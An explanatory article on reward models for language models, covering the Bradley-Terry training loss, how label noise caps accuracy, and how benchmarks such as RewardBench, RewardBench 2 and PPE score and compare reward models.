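# Benchmarks for reward models and how their accuracy scales with preference data

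## What is a reward model, and what does its accuracy measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers want this number to reflect how good the answer is, or how much people would prefer it. They use reward models because for most requests nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. A short program can check a sum, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a summary has left out the most important point. Developers therefore collect many judgments about answers and train a model to predict them.

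The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-N sampling is simpler. It draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They draw many answers, rank them by reward, and train a language model on the top ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, describes all of these uses. Only the order of the rewards matters in best-of-N sampling, but their size also matters in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm makes a bigger adjustment for an answer that scores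 far above the rest.

### Preference pairs

The basic data for a reward model is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected their pairs through a chat window. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate set of conversations, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The interface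 also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to discard the pairs with the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They therefore put all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step.

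Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect human labels costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and many teams use labels from a language model instead. One of the two training sets that Malik and colleagues used has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

### From a word predictor to a single number

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The last layer turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

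To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a much smaller one, usually called the head. The head computes a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. Developers read this number at the final token of the answer, because only that token's hidden state is computed from the whole prompt and the whole answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) started the head with random weights and then trained the model on human comparisons of summaries.

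The design has hardly changed since. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes it as standard, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise replaces the word predictor with a single linear layer. The design also works at scale, as in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where the reward model has a linear head on a language model with 72 billion parameters.

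Training normally changes the rest of the network along with the head. *OR Else* (2026) reports a reward model whose underlying language model, with about a billion parameters, stayed frozen while a somewhat larger head of about a million parameters learned from 8,000 pairs. The reward model ranked only 60 to 61% of its own training pairs correctly. The small, compressed base model and small dataset may explain part of that, so the result is weak evidence about frozen models in general.

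A reward model of this kind is called a scalar reward model. The main alternative is the generative judge, a language model prompted to compare answers or rate one. It needs no new head, and often no extra training. With the well-known judge prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail scalar models on reward model benchmarks. The gap was modest in the results of Malik and colleagues, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, averaged 79.5%, against 84.1% for the best scalar model, which had only 8 billion parameters. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may rank differently.

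### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

A preference pair has no reward written on it. It records only which answer won, so training needs a rule that connects rewards to wins. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the probability of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward:

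$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the reward of the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

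The training loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal. It approaches zero as the chosen answer's reward rises further above the rejected answer's, and grows without limit as the chosen answer's reward falls further below.

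Two pairs are enough to see how this works (own calculation):

| Pair | Reward of chosen answer | Reward of rejected answer | Difference | Probability | Loss | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 | no |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Here it is 1 of 2, or 50%, and the average loss is 0.64.

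Accuracy depends only on which reward in a pair is larger, while the loss also depends on the margin. Raising the chosen answer's reward in pair 1 from 2.0 to 5.0 cuts that pair's loss from 0.37 to 0.02, but accuracy stays at 1 of 2. Raising the rejected answer's reward in pair 2 from 0.9 to 4.5 makes a small error much larger and increases that pair's loss from 0.91 to 4.02, but accuracy is still 1 of 2. Lowering that reward from 0.9 to 0.49 instead, just below the chosen answer's, raises accuracy to 2 of 2, even though the two rewards are now almost equal.

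The size of the margin indicates how likely a ranking is to be correct. Bai and colleagues sorted test pairs by the difference in reward. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose with the difference almost exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

A reward model's margins can shrink substantially with little loss of accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models, small by current standards, on the altered data. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset still reached at least 90% of their best accuracy. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Bai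 and colleagues' data, kept 79% of its best accuracy. The predicted probabilities, however, clustered around 0.5.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose people prefer one answer 90% of the time. After 30% of the labels flip, that answer wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A reward model that learns the new odds still ranks the pair the same way, but the difference in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66 (own calculation).

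### Recipes, checkpoints and seeds

Each accuracy figure comes from a checkpoint, which is one model trained with a particular recipe. A recipe consists of the base model, the preference pairs and the training settings. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the head's starting weights and the order of the pairs, so one recipe gives somewhat different scores with different seeds. The standard error of an estimate, such as a score or a difference between two scores, is the standard deviation of that estimate.

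### Why 72% can be a good score

Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, with three seeds. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as a second labeler would have.

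The test labels are themselves partly wrong, and that caps the score. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer a share *a* of the time, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.25, this gives a measured accuracy of 0.7125 + 0.0125 = 72.5% (own calculation). Even a perfect model would score only 75%. Label noise also shrinks the measured gaps between models. Measured accuracy is linear in *a* with slope 1 − 2*e*, so at *e* = 0.25 a true improvement of 4 points shows up as 2.

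A quarter may be too high an estimate of the share of wrong labels. The usual evidence is how often people agree. Shen and colleagues cite 76% for summarization and 73% for general instructions, while the original papers report 77%, between labelers and researchers, and the 72.6% above. Agreement of 75% can mean that fewer than 25% of labels are wrong, because either person's error can cause a disagreement. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, applies this reasoning to experts who chose among three options and agreed 71.7% of the time. If their errors are independent, each expert is right about 84% of the time. With two options, the same reasoning implies that agreement of 73 to 76% corresponds to labels that are right 84 to 86% of the time (own calculation). A perfect model would then score about 85%, and a model that scores 72% would be right about 81% of the time.

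The ceiling on accuracy depends on why people disagree. If they make random mistakes on pairs that do have a better answer, the ceiling is about 85%. If about half of the pairs are toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest, nobody can predict the toss-ups, and the ceiling is the agreement rate, around 75%. Real data probably lies between the two. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has some evidence for toss-ups. A language model's labels matched the human ones on 75% of pairs with uncontroversial labels but on only 63% of subjective ones. Another result is evidence for mistakes. In a small sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. This would be very unlikely if the agreement rate between people were a hard limit on accuracy.

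The agreement figures for labelers date from 2020 and 2022, but newer ones look similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The best automatic scorer, a language model that writes a marking scheme for each question, reached 65.7%. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound and attribute most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. That bound holds only if the experts disagree on pairs where neither report is clearly better. The labels are majority votes of the three experts, so if the disagreements are instead independent mistakes, the labels are right about 92% of the time (own calculation). A scorer could then do much better than 71.4%.

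A reward model that scores 72% on human labels predicts a person's choice about as well as another person does, but this doesn't show that the model is nearly perfect.

Benchmark builders can avoid much of the problem by choosing questions whose answers someone can check. Malik and colleagues did this in RewardBench 2, partly because they thought human preferences were too subjective to serve as a target. They also had the model choose among four answers instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. A score of 72% on RewardBench 2 is therefore not comparable to 72% on human preference pairs.

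## How do the main benchmarks turn judgments into a score?

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers that a person or program has already labeled better or worse. The reward model scores each answer on its own, and the benchmark's code counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. The same reward model can get very different results on two benchmarks because their labels come from different sources, one has four answers per prompt and the other two, or their builders average the results differently.

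### RewardBench

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from existing preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pointed out that disagreement between labelers limits accuracy on those test sets to 60–70%. They wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or false statement in the other, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right. Their benchmark is now outdated as a test of leading models, but later builders have reused its categories and sometimes its prompts.

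It has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories and 23 subsets. The last column below shows how many points one misjudged pair takes off the final score (own calculation).

| Category | Pairs | Subsets | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected answer | Cost of one wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 5 | Strong model against weak model, or high rating against low rating | 0.070 |
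| Chat Hard | 456 | 6 | Answers with close ratings, or a polished answer to a slightly different request | 0.055 |
| Safety | 740 | 5 | Refusal against harmful answer, or helpful answer against needless refusal | 0.034 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 7 | Working code against buggy code, or a correct math solution against a wrong one | 0.013 (code), 0.028 (math) |

In *RewardBench*, every pair counts the same within each of the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety categories. Reasoning has 984 code pairs but only 447 math pairs, so Lambert and colleagues gave the math pairs extra weight to make math and code each count for half of the category. The benchmark's code repository includes sample results for a model that ranked 132 math pairs (29.5%) and 628 code pairs (63.8%) correctly. Its Reasoning score is the average of the two percentages, 46.7%. Counting all 1,431 pairs equally would give 53.1% (own calculation).

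The final RewardBench score is usually the mean of the four category scores, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The original RewardBench paper also includes a fifth category, Prior Sets, with about 17,000 pairs from older test sets. It gives this category half the weight of the others because the labels are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. The top model in the paper, ArmoRM, scores 89.0 with Prior Sets and 90.8 without (own calculation). A few models in the same table have no result for Prior Sets, and their scores match the plain four-category mean. A gap of one or two points between RewardBench scores from different papers may therefore come from a difference in formula.

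Top scores on the benchmark soon left little room for improvement. By October 2024, Wang and colleagues' best model had reached 94.1 on a leaderboard with more than 140 entries.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released the successor in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They wanted prompts that were new to reward models. About 70% are questions people typed to chatbots, taken from an unreleased part of the WildChat collection. They also checked that no prompt overlapped with twenty common language-model tests. From about 3,000 candidates, they kept 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of these, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

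| Domain | Prompts | Where the answers come from | Who or what checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Language models answer normally, or under an instruction to make subtle errors | GPT-4o labels each answer, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to pick the same one of the four |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Models answer a prompt with an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tests the constraint |
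| Math | 183 | Several models answer five times each, and the majority answer becomes the reference | A small language model compares answers with the reference, then the team checks every item |
| Safety | 450 | Models respond to requests from CoCoNot, a dataset about when to refuse | GPT-4o applies written criteria, then the team checks every item |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt | The team checks the method, but not every item |
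| Ties | 102 | The team writes questions with many correct answers, with help from AI models | The team checks by hand |

The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter u, but not whether an answer that obeys the constraint but reads badly is better than a good one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues dealt with this by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that their general quality is similar, and by dropping the constraints that damaged the writing most.

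The team kept a Factuality item only if two language models agreed on the label, which removed about 30% of the items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two, had therefore picked the labeled answer on every remaining item. Yet it scored only 73.3% on Factuality when the team later tested it as a judge on the finished benchmark, so the agreement behind these labels is less stable than it sounds. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the team filtered with a prompt to pick the most accurate answer but tested with a general judging prompt. Chance may also contribute, since a model does not always give the same verdict twice.

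Malik and colleagues also found that reward models had the most trouble with Factuality when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, the kind language models make on their own. Errors made on request were easier to catch. Natural errors alone would have produced too few items, so the researchers used both kinds. The Factuality score therefore probably overstates how well a reward model catches natural errors.

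In the Safety domain, the correct answer always declines the request, at least in part, and the three wrong answers comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals, even for harmless questions, could therefore score very well. The older RewardBench tests for this fault with 250 pairs built from harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

### Why four answers are harder than two

Best-of-4 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one correct answer gets the highest reward of the four. To get a RewardBench 2 prompt right, a reward model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this on about 73% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the three comparisons were independent.

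The three comparisons in a best-of-4 test are not independent, because they all involve the same correct answer. If the reward model scores that answer too low, the answer may lose every comparison, and if the model scores it very high, it will probably win them all. With random rewards, the correct answer wins each comparison half the time, so independence would imply a best-of-4 accuracy of 12.5%. The actual accuracy is 25%, because the correct answer is equally likely to rank in any of the four places. Once it has beaten two wrong answers, its chance of beating the third is 75% rather than 50%. Prompts also differ in difficulty, which makes errors cluster further.

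The same pairwise accuracy can correspond to different best-of-4 accuracies. With 90% of comparisons correct, best-of-4 accuracy can range from 70%, if no prompt has more than one error, to 90%, if errors always come three to a prompt. It is 78% if the correct answer's reward and the wrong answers' rewards vary independently around their averages, following bell curves of the same width (own calculation).

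*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports both numbers for the same reward models, on a benchmark with four answers per prompt. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy, which has 8 billion parameters, ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly and put the right answer first on 49.16% of prompts. If the three comparisons per prompt were independent, the second figure would be 34%, while the bell-curve model predicts 47% (own calculation). So the shared correct answer accounts for most of the gap between 34% and 49.16%, and uneven difficulty could account for the remaining two points.

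Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. For a model with 90% pairwise accuracy, choosing among four answers instead of two would by itself lower the score by 12 to 17 points. A good part of the drop could therefore come from the new format rather than from harder prompts.

The change gives strong reward models more room to improve. It also lowers chance accuracy to 25%, so a score in the low 50s, which would be barely better than guessing on pairs, is well above chance.

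### The Ties score

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model would score red and green about the same and both well above brown. Best-of-4 accuracy can't measure this, so Malik and colleagues score the Ties domain with two tests, which together account for the order of the scores and the size of the margins between them.

The order test requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one:

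$$\min r_{\text{correct}} > \max r_{\text{wrong}}$$

The margin test requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min r_{\text{correct}} - \max r_{\text{wrong}} > \max r_{\text{correct}} - \min r_{\text{correct}}$$

Here is how three imaginary reward models would fare with three correct answers and one wrong one (own calculation):

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap, violet to brown | Spread, red to violet | Order test | Margin test |
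|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | pass | pass |
| B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | pass | fail |
| C | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 2.8 | fail | fail |

Model B scores the colors of the rainbow above wrong answers, but it arbitrarily scores "red" much higher than the other correct colors. In reinforcement learning, this could push a language model toward answering "red" every time.

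The spread can't be negative, so any model that passes the margin test also passes the order test. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 10 to each, would change neither result. The paper and Ai2's public leaderboard both describe the final figure as a weighted score of accuracy and margin, but the paper doesn't give the weights. Model B earns partial credit, but calculating its exact score requires the weights from the scoring code.

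Chance is below 25% in this domain. With seven correct and seven wrong answers, random rewards would pass the order test about once in 3,400 tries (own calculation). Chance for the overall RewardBench 2 score is therefore a little under 25%.

Many researchers leave the domain out because its format doesn't suit their method. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it, sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains for development, and tests on the remaining 1,263. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also drops it and uses 1,753 prompts. Neither result is directly comparable with a six-domain average.

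### Scoring a judge that writes text

A generative judge produces text, which has to be converted into a right or wrong result. Malik and colleagues tried two methods. In the ranking method, the judge sees the prompt with all four answers and names the best. In the rating method, it sees one answer at a time and gives it a whole number from 1 to 10, and the highest rating wins. Ai2's code uses ranking unless the user asks for ratings, except on Ties, where it always uses ratings because some prompts have more than 20 answers, too many to compare at once.

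Ratings often produce ties. Suppose a judge rates the correct answer 8 and the three wrong ones 8, 6 and 5. Malik and colleagues award half a point for this two-way tie, a third of a point for a three-way tie at the top and a quarter for a four-way tie. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* awards nothing for any of these ties, because it requires the correct answer to be the only winner. If the correct answer shares the top rating with one other answer on a fifth of the prompts, the two rules give scores 10 percentage points apart. A judge that rated every answer 7 would score 25% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

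Such ties can be very common, depending on the task. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same rating in more than 40 to 60% of comparisons. The paper's own reward models tied in about 1% or less. Ties probably also explain why a 7-billion-parameter judge that rated answers one at a time in RMGAP ranked only 43.8% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the preferred answer's reward is strictly higher, so every tie is an error.

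Some judges can only compare two answers at a time, so they need a different scoring rule. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped, because many judges favor whichever answer comes first or last. If the two verdicts conflict, the comparison counts as a tie. RewardBench 2 has one correct answer and three rivals per prompt, so each prompt takes six judgments. The prompt is scored as a win if the correct answer beats all three rivals, a loss if any rival beats it, and a tie otherwise.

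A reward model that outputs a decimal number avoids nearly all of these problems. It scores each answer separately, so there is no order to swap, and exact ties are rare. For judges, Malik and colleagues ran both ranking and rating and reported whichever gave the better score. This is reasonable when nobody knows a model's best prompt, but choosing the method after seeing the results slightly favors the judges. However, they note that commercial providers' safety filters may have blocked some Safety prompts, which would put the judges at a disadvantage.

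### Where other benchmarks get their prompts and labels

*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. These pairs cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, for a total of 81,760 answers, all labeled for correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists the five tests the prompts come from, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and programming.

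The table compares these with seven other sets, including RMGAP and LegalRewardBench, both from 2026. Huang, Zhou and colleagues built LegalRewardBench from legal tasks in Chinese (*LEGALREWARDBENCH*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | What supplies the label | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing tests and datasets | Known answers, ratings and human checks | Pairs | 2,985 pairs |
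| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unreleased chatbot queries | Programs, language models and human checks | One correct of four, plus Ties | 1,865 prompts |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena users | Users' votes | Pairs | 16,038 pairs |
| PPE, correctness | Five existing tests | Known answers | Best-of-N, up to 32 | 2,555 prompts |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompt pool | Correctness, with style varied on purpose | Three chosen and three rejected | 1,327 prompts |
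| RMB | Public chatbot queries | A language model as judge | Pairs and best-of-N | 49 scenarios |
| JudgeBench | Questions with factual or logical answers | Correctness | Pairs | 620 pairs |
| RMGAP | Existing tests, with prompts rewritten by language models | The answer for which the prompt was written | Pairs and one correct of four | 1,097 sets of four answers |
| LegalRewardBench | Legal exams, benchmarks and in-house tasks | Scores against written criteria, confirmed by a person | Pairs | 1,331 pairs |

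The votes in PPE come closest to what developers usually mean by human preference, but they contain the noise described in the previous section, which shrinks the measured gaps between models. Malik and colleagues ran 14 of their properly trained reward models on several benchmarks. Scores ranged from 59.5 to 63.5 on PPE's human preference pairs and from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2. Label noise is probably one reason for the narrower range on PPE.

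Using questions with known answers removes most of that noise, but the prompts in PPE's correctness part come from tests that developers already use to evaluate finished language models. Malik and colleagues object to this because a model may have seen the questions before, and because a reward model benchmark built on a math test will naturally predict results on that test. But with 32 answers per prompt, researchers can simulate best-of-N sampling for many values of N, which four answers don't allow.

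RMB covers a wide range of everyday requests, but a language model judges which answer is better. A high score means that the reward model agrees with that judge, including where the judge is wrong.

Reward models often favor answers that are long or nicely formatted, and RM-Bench tests for this bias. Each prompt has three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one, which differ in style and length. This gives nine comparisons, and in some of them the rejected answer is longer or better formatted. A reward model that mostly responds to style will fail those comparisons, even if it does well when both answers look alike.

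JudgeBench also focuses on correctness. It has 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o and 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so their errors may not resemble those of current models.

RMGAP tests whether a reward model can pick which of four acceptable answers best fits a prompt. Zhou and Li had language models answer the same request in four styles, varying formality, detail, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, meant to fit only that answer. For example, among the answers to a request to define armed robbery, a terse, formal one goes with a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each set of four answers has 12 prompts. Two language models reviewed the results, a third settled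 their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. The best reward model got only about 49% of the best-of-4 choices right. This may reflect a real weakness in reward models, or it may be partly because more than one answer suits some prompts.

Huang and colleagues relied more on people. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each task, and a program or a language model scored answers from about 30 models against them. In each pair, the chosen answer had to score at least 10% higher than the rejected one and rank in the top half. An annotator then checked each pair, and the team kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, or about 67, two people agreed 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. The best judge scored 86.9% on the full benchmark, another sign that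 agreement between two people does not strictly limit a judge's score.

### How far do the benchmarks agree?

Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and compared their scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. They report Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Every pair of benchmarks had a correlation between 0.89 and 0.98, which suggests that a developer's choice among them would make little difference.

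But Malik and colleagues deliberately made three of the 17 models very bad, for comparison, by training them on preference data with flipped labels. These three score 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. The last score is far below chance because that model has learned to prefer wrong answers. Any reasonable benchmark will put such models at the bottom, and a few extreme points like these can produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

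The paper prints all the scores, so it is possible to recompute the correlations without the broken models (own calculation):

| Benchmarks compared | All 17 models | Without the 3 broken models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |
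| RM-Bench and PPE correctness | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench and RewardBench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| RM-Bench and PPE human preference | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| PPE correctness and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| PPE correctness and PPE human preference | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| RewardBench and PPE human preference | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The correlations drop from a range of 0.89–0.98 to 0.26–0.90. The lower figures are rough because they come from only 14 models, some of which differ only in training settings. Correlations also tend to fall when the models compared are more alike, and scores on PPE's human preference pairs span only four points, which leaves little variation for another benchmark to match. Still, the right-hand column is more relevant to a developer choosing a reward model, because the candidates are all decent and none are deliberately broken.

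Two of the 14 models illustrate the disagreement. Both started from the same base model and trained at the same learning rate for one pass over their data. One learned from the 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labeled, and the other from about 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team selected from existing datasets. The Skywork-trained model leads by 8.3 points on RewardBench and 5.8 on RewardBench 2, but trails by 0.8 on RM-Bench, 1.3 on PPE correctness and 2.5 on PPE human preference. The deficits are small, and some may be noise, but the large lead on the two RewardBenches does not carry over to the other three benchmarks.

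This may be because developers have tuned their data and methods to the older RewardBench, as Malik and colleagues also suspect. They found that scores on the two RewardBenches track each other less closely for other teams' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark.

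## What do category scores show that the average hides?

Two reward models with nearly the same RewardBench 2 average can have different strengths. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the average scores of the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B are about one point apart. Gemini leads by 13 points on Math, while the Skywork model leads by 16 on Focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt.

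| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4 (judge) | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.5 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 61.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 89.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 80.5 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.1 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Average | 79.5 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

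The average gives all six domains equal weight, which suits few real uses. On Math and Precise Instruction Following alone, Gemini averages 75.9 and the Skywork model 63.5. On Safety and Focus alone, the Skywork model averages 95.2 and Gemini 84.3 (own calculation). Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, advises users in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* to choose by the "dimensions that matter most to them".

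### The best scores in late 2026

The highest published six-domain average appears to be 86.5, from an experimental 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for a system that uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* reports a score of 85.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, but that figure excludes the Ties category and weights every prompt equally. Scored the same way, the experimental Skywork model would get 91.1% (own calculation). Stronger judges than Haiku 4.5 now exist and may do better.

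The Skywork model scores 99.2 on Focus and 97.3 on Safety, so these two domains can hardly separate the best models any more. It scores 87.9 on Factuality, 83.9 on Ties, 83.1 on Math and only 67.8 on Precise Instruction Following, which accounts for 40% of the points it misses across the six domains (own calculation). Haiku 4.5 scores about the same on Precise Instruction Following (68.1).

### What the training data contributes

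Finished models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show where a profile comes from. Malik and colleagues therefore trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They used the two datasets from the previous section, the one that GPT-4o labeled (the Tulu mix) and the one that the Skywork team selected (the Skywork mix).

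The first three columns of figures below are for one base model, Tulu 8B SFT, an open language model from Ai2 trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but not yet on preferences. The last column is the average difference over five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (own calculation).

| Domain | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both | Skywork minus Tulu, five base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
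| Factuality | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 | −10.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 | +1.0 |
| Math | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 | −0.2 |
| Safety | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 | +6.8 |
| Focus | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 | +15.3 |
| Ties | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 | +2.3 |
| Average | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | +2.4 |

Models trained on the Skywork mix have slightly higher averages than those trained on the Tulu mix, with much higher scores on Focus and much lower scores on Factuality. The sign of the difference is the same for all five base models in Focus, Factuality and Safety, and depends on the base model in the other three domains. Training on both mixes keeps nearly all of the Tulu mix's Factuality score but lowers the Focus score by 1.5 to 4.8 points compared with the Skywork mix alone. Each figure comes from the best of several training runs, so a gap of a point or two means little.

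The contents of the Skywork mix suggest a reason. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected answer looks well made but contains a specific error, and about 6,700 pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance. These resemble the Focus and Safety domains. But resemblance to a domain isn't enough, since nearly 30,000 pairs, more than a third of the mix, are about math and bring no general advantage on Math. Perhaps this is because another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the better answer in those pairs, and nobody checked the solutions.

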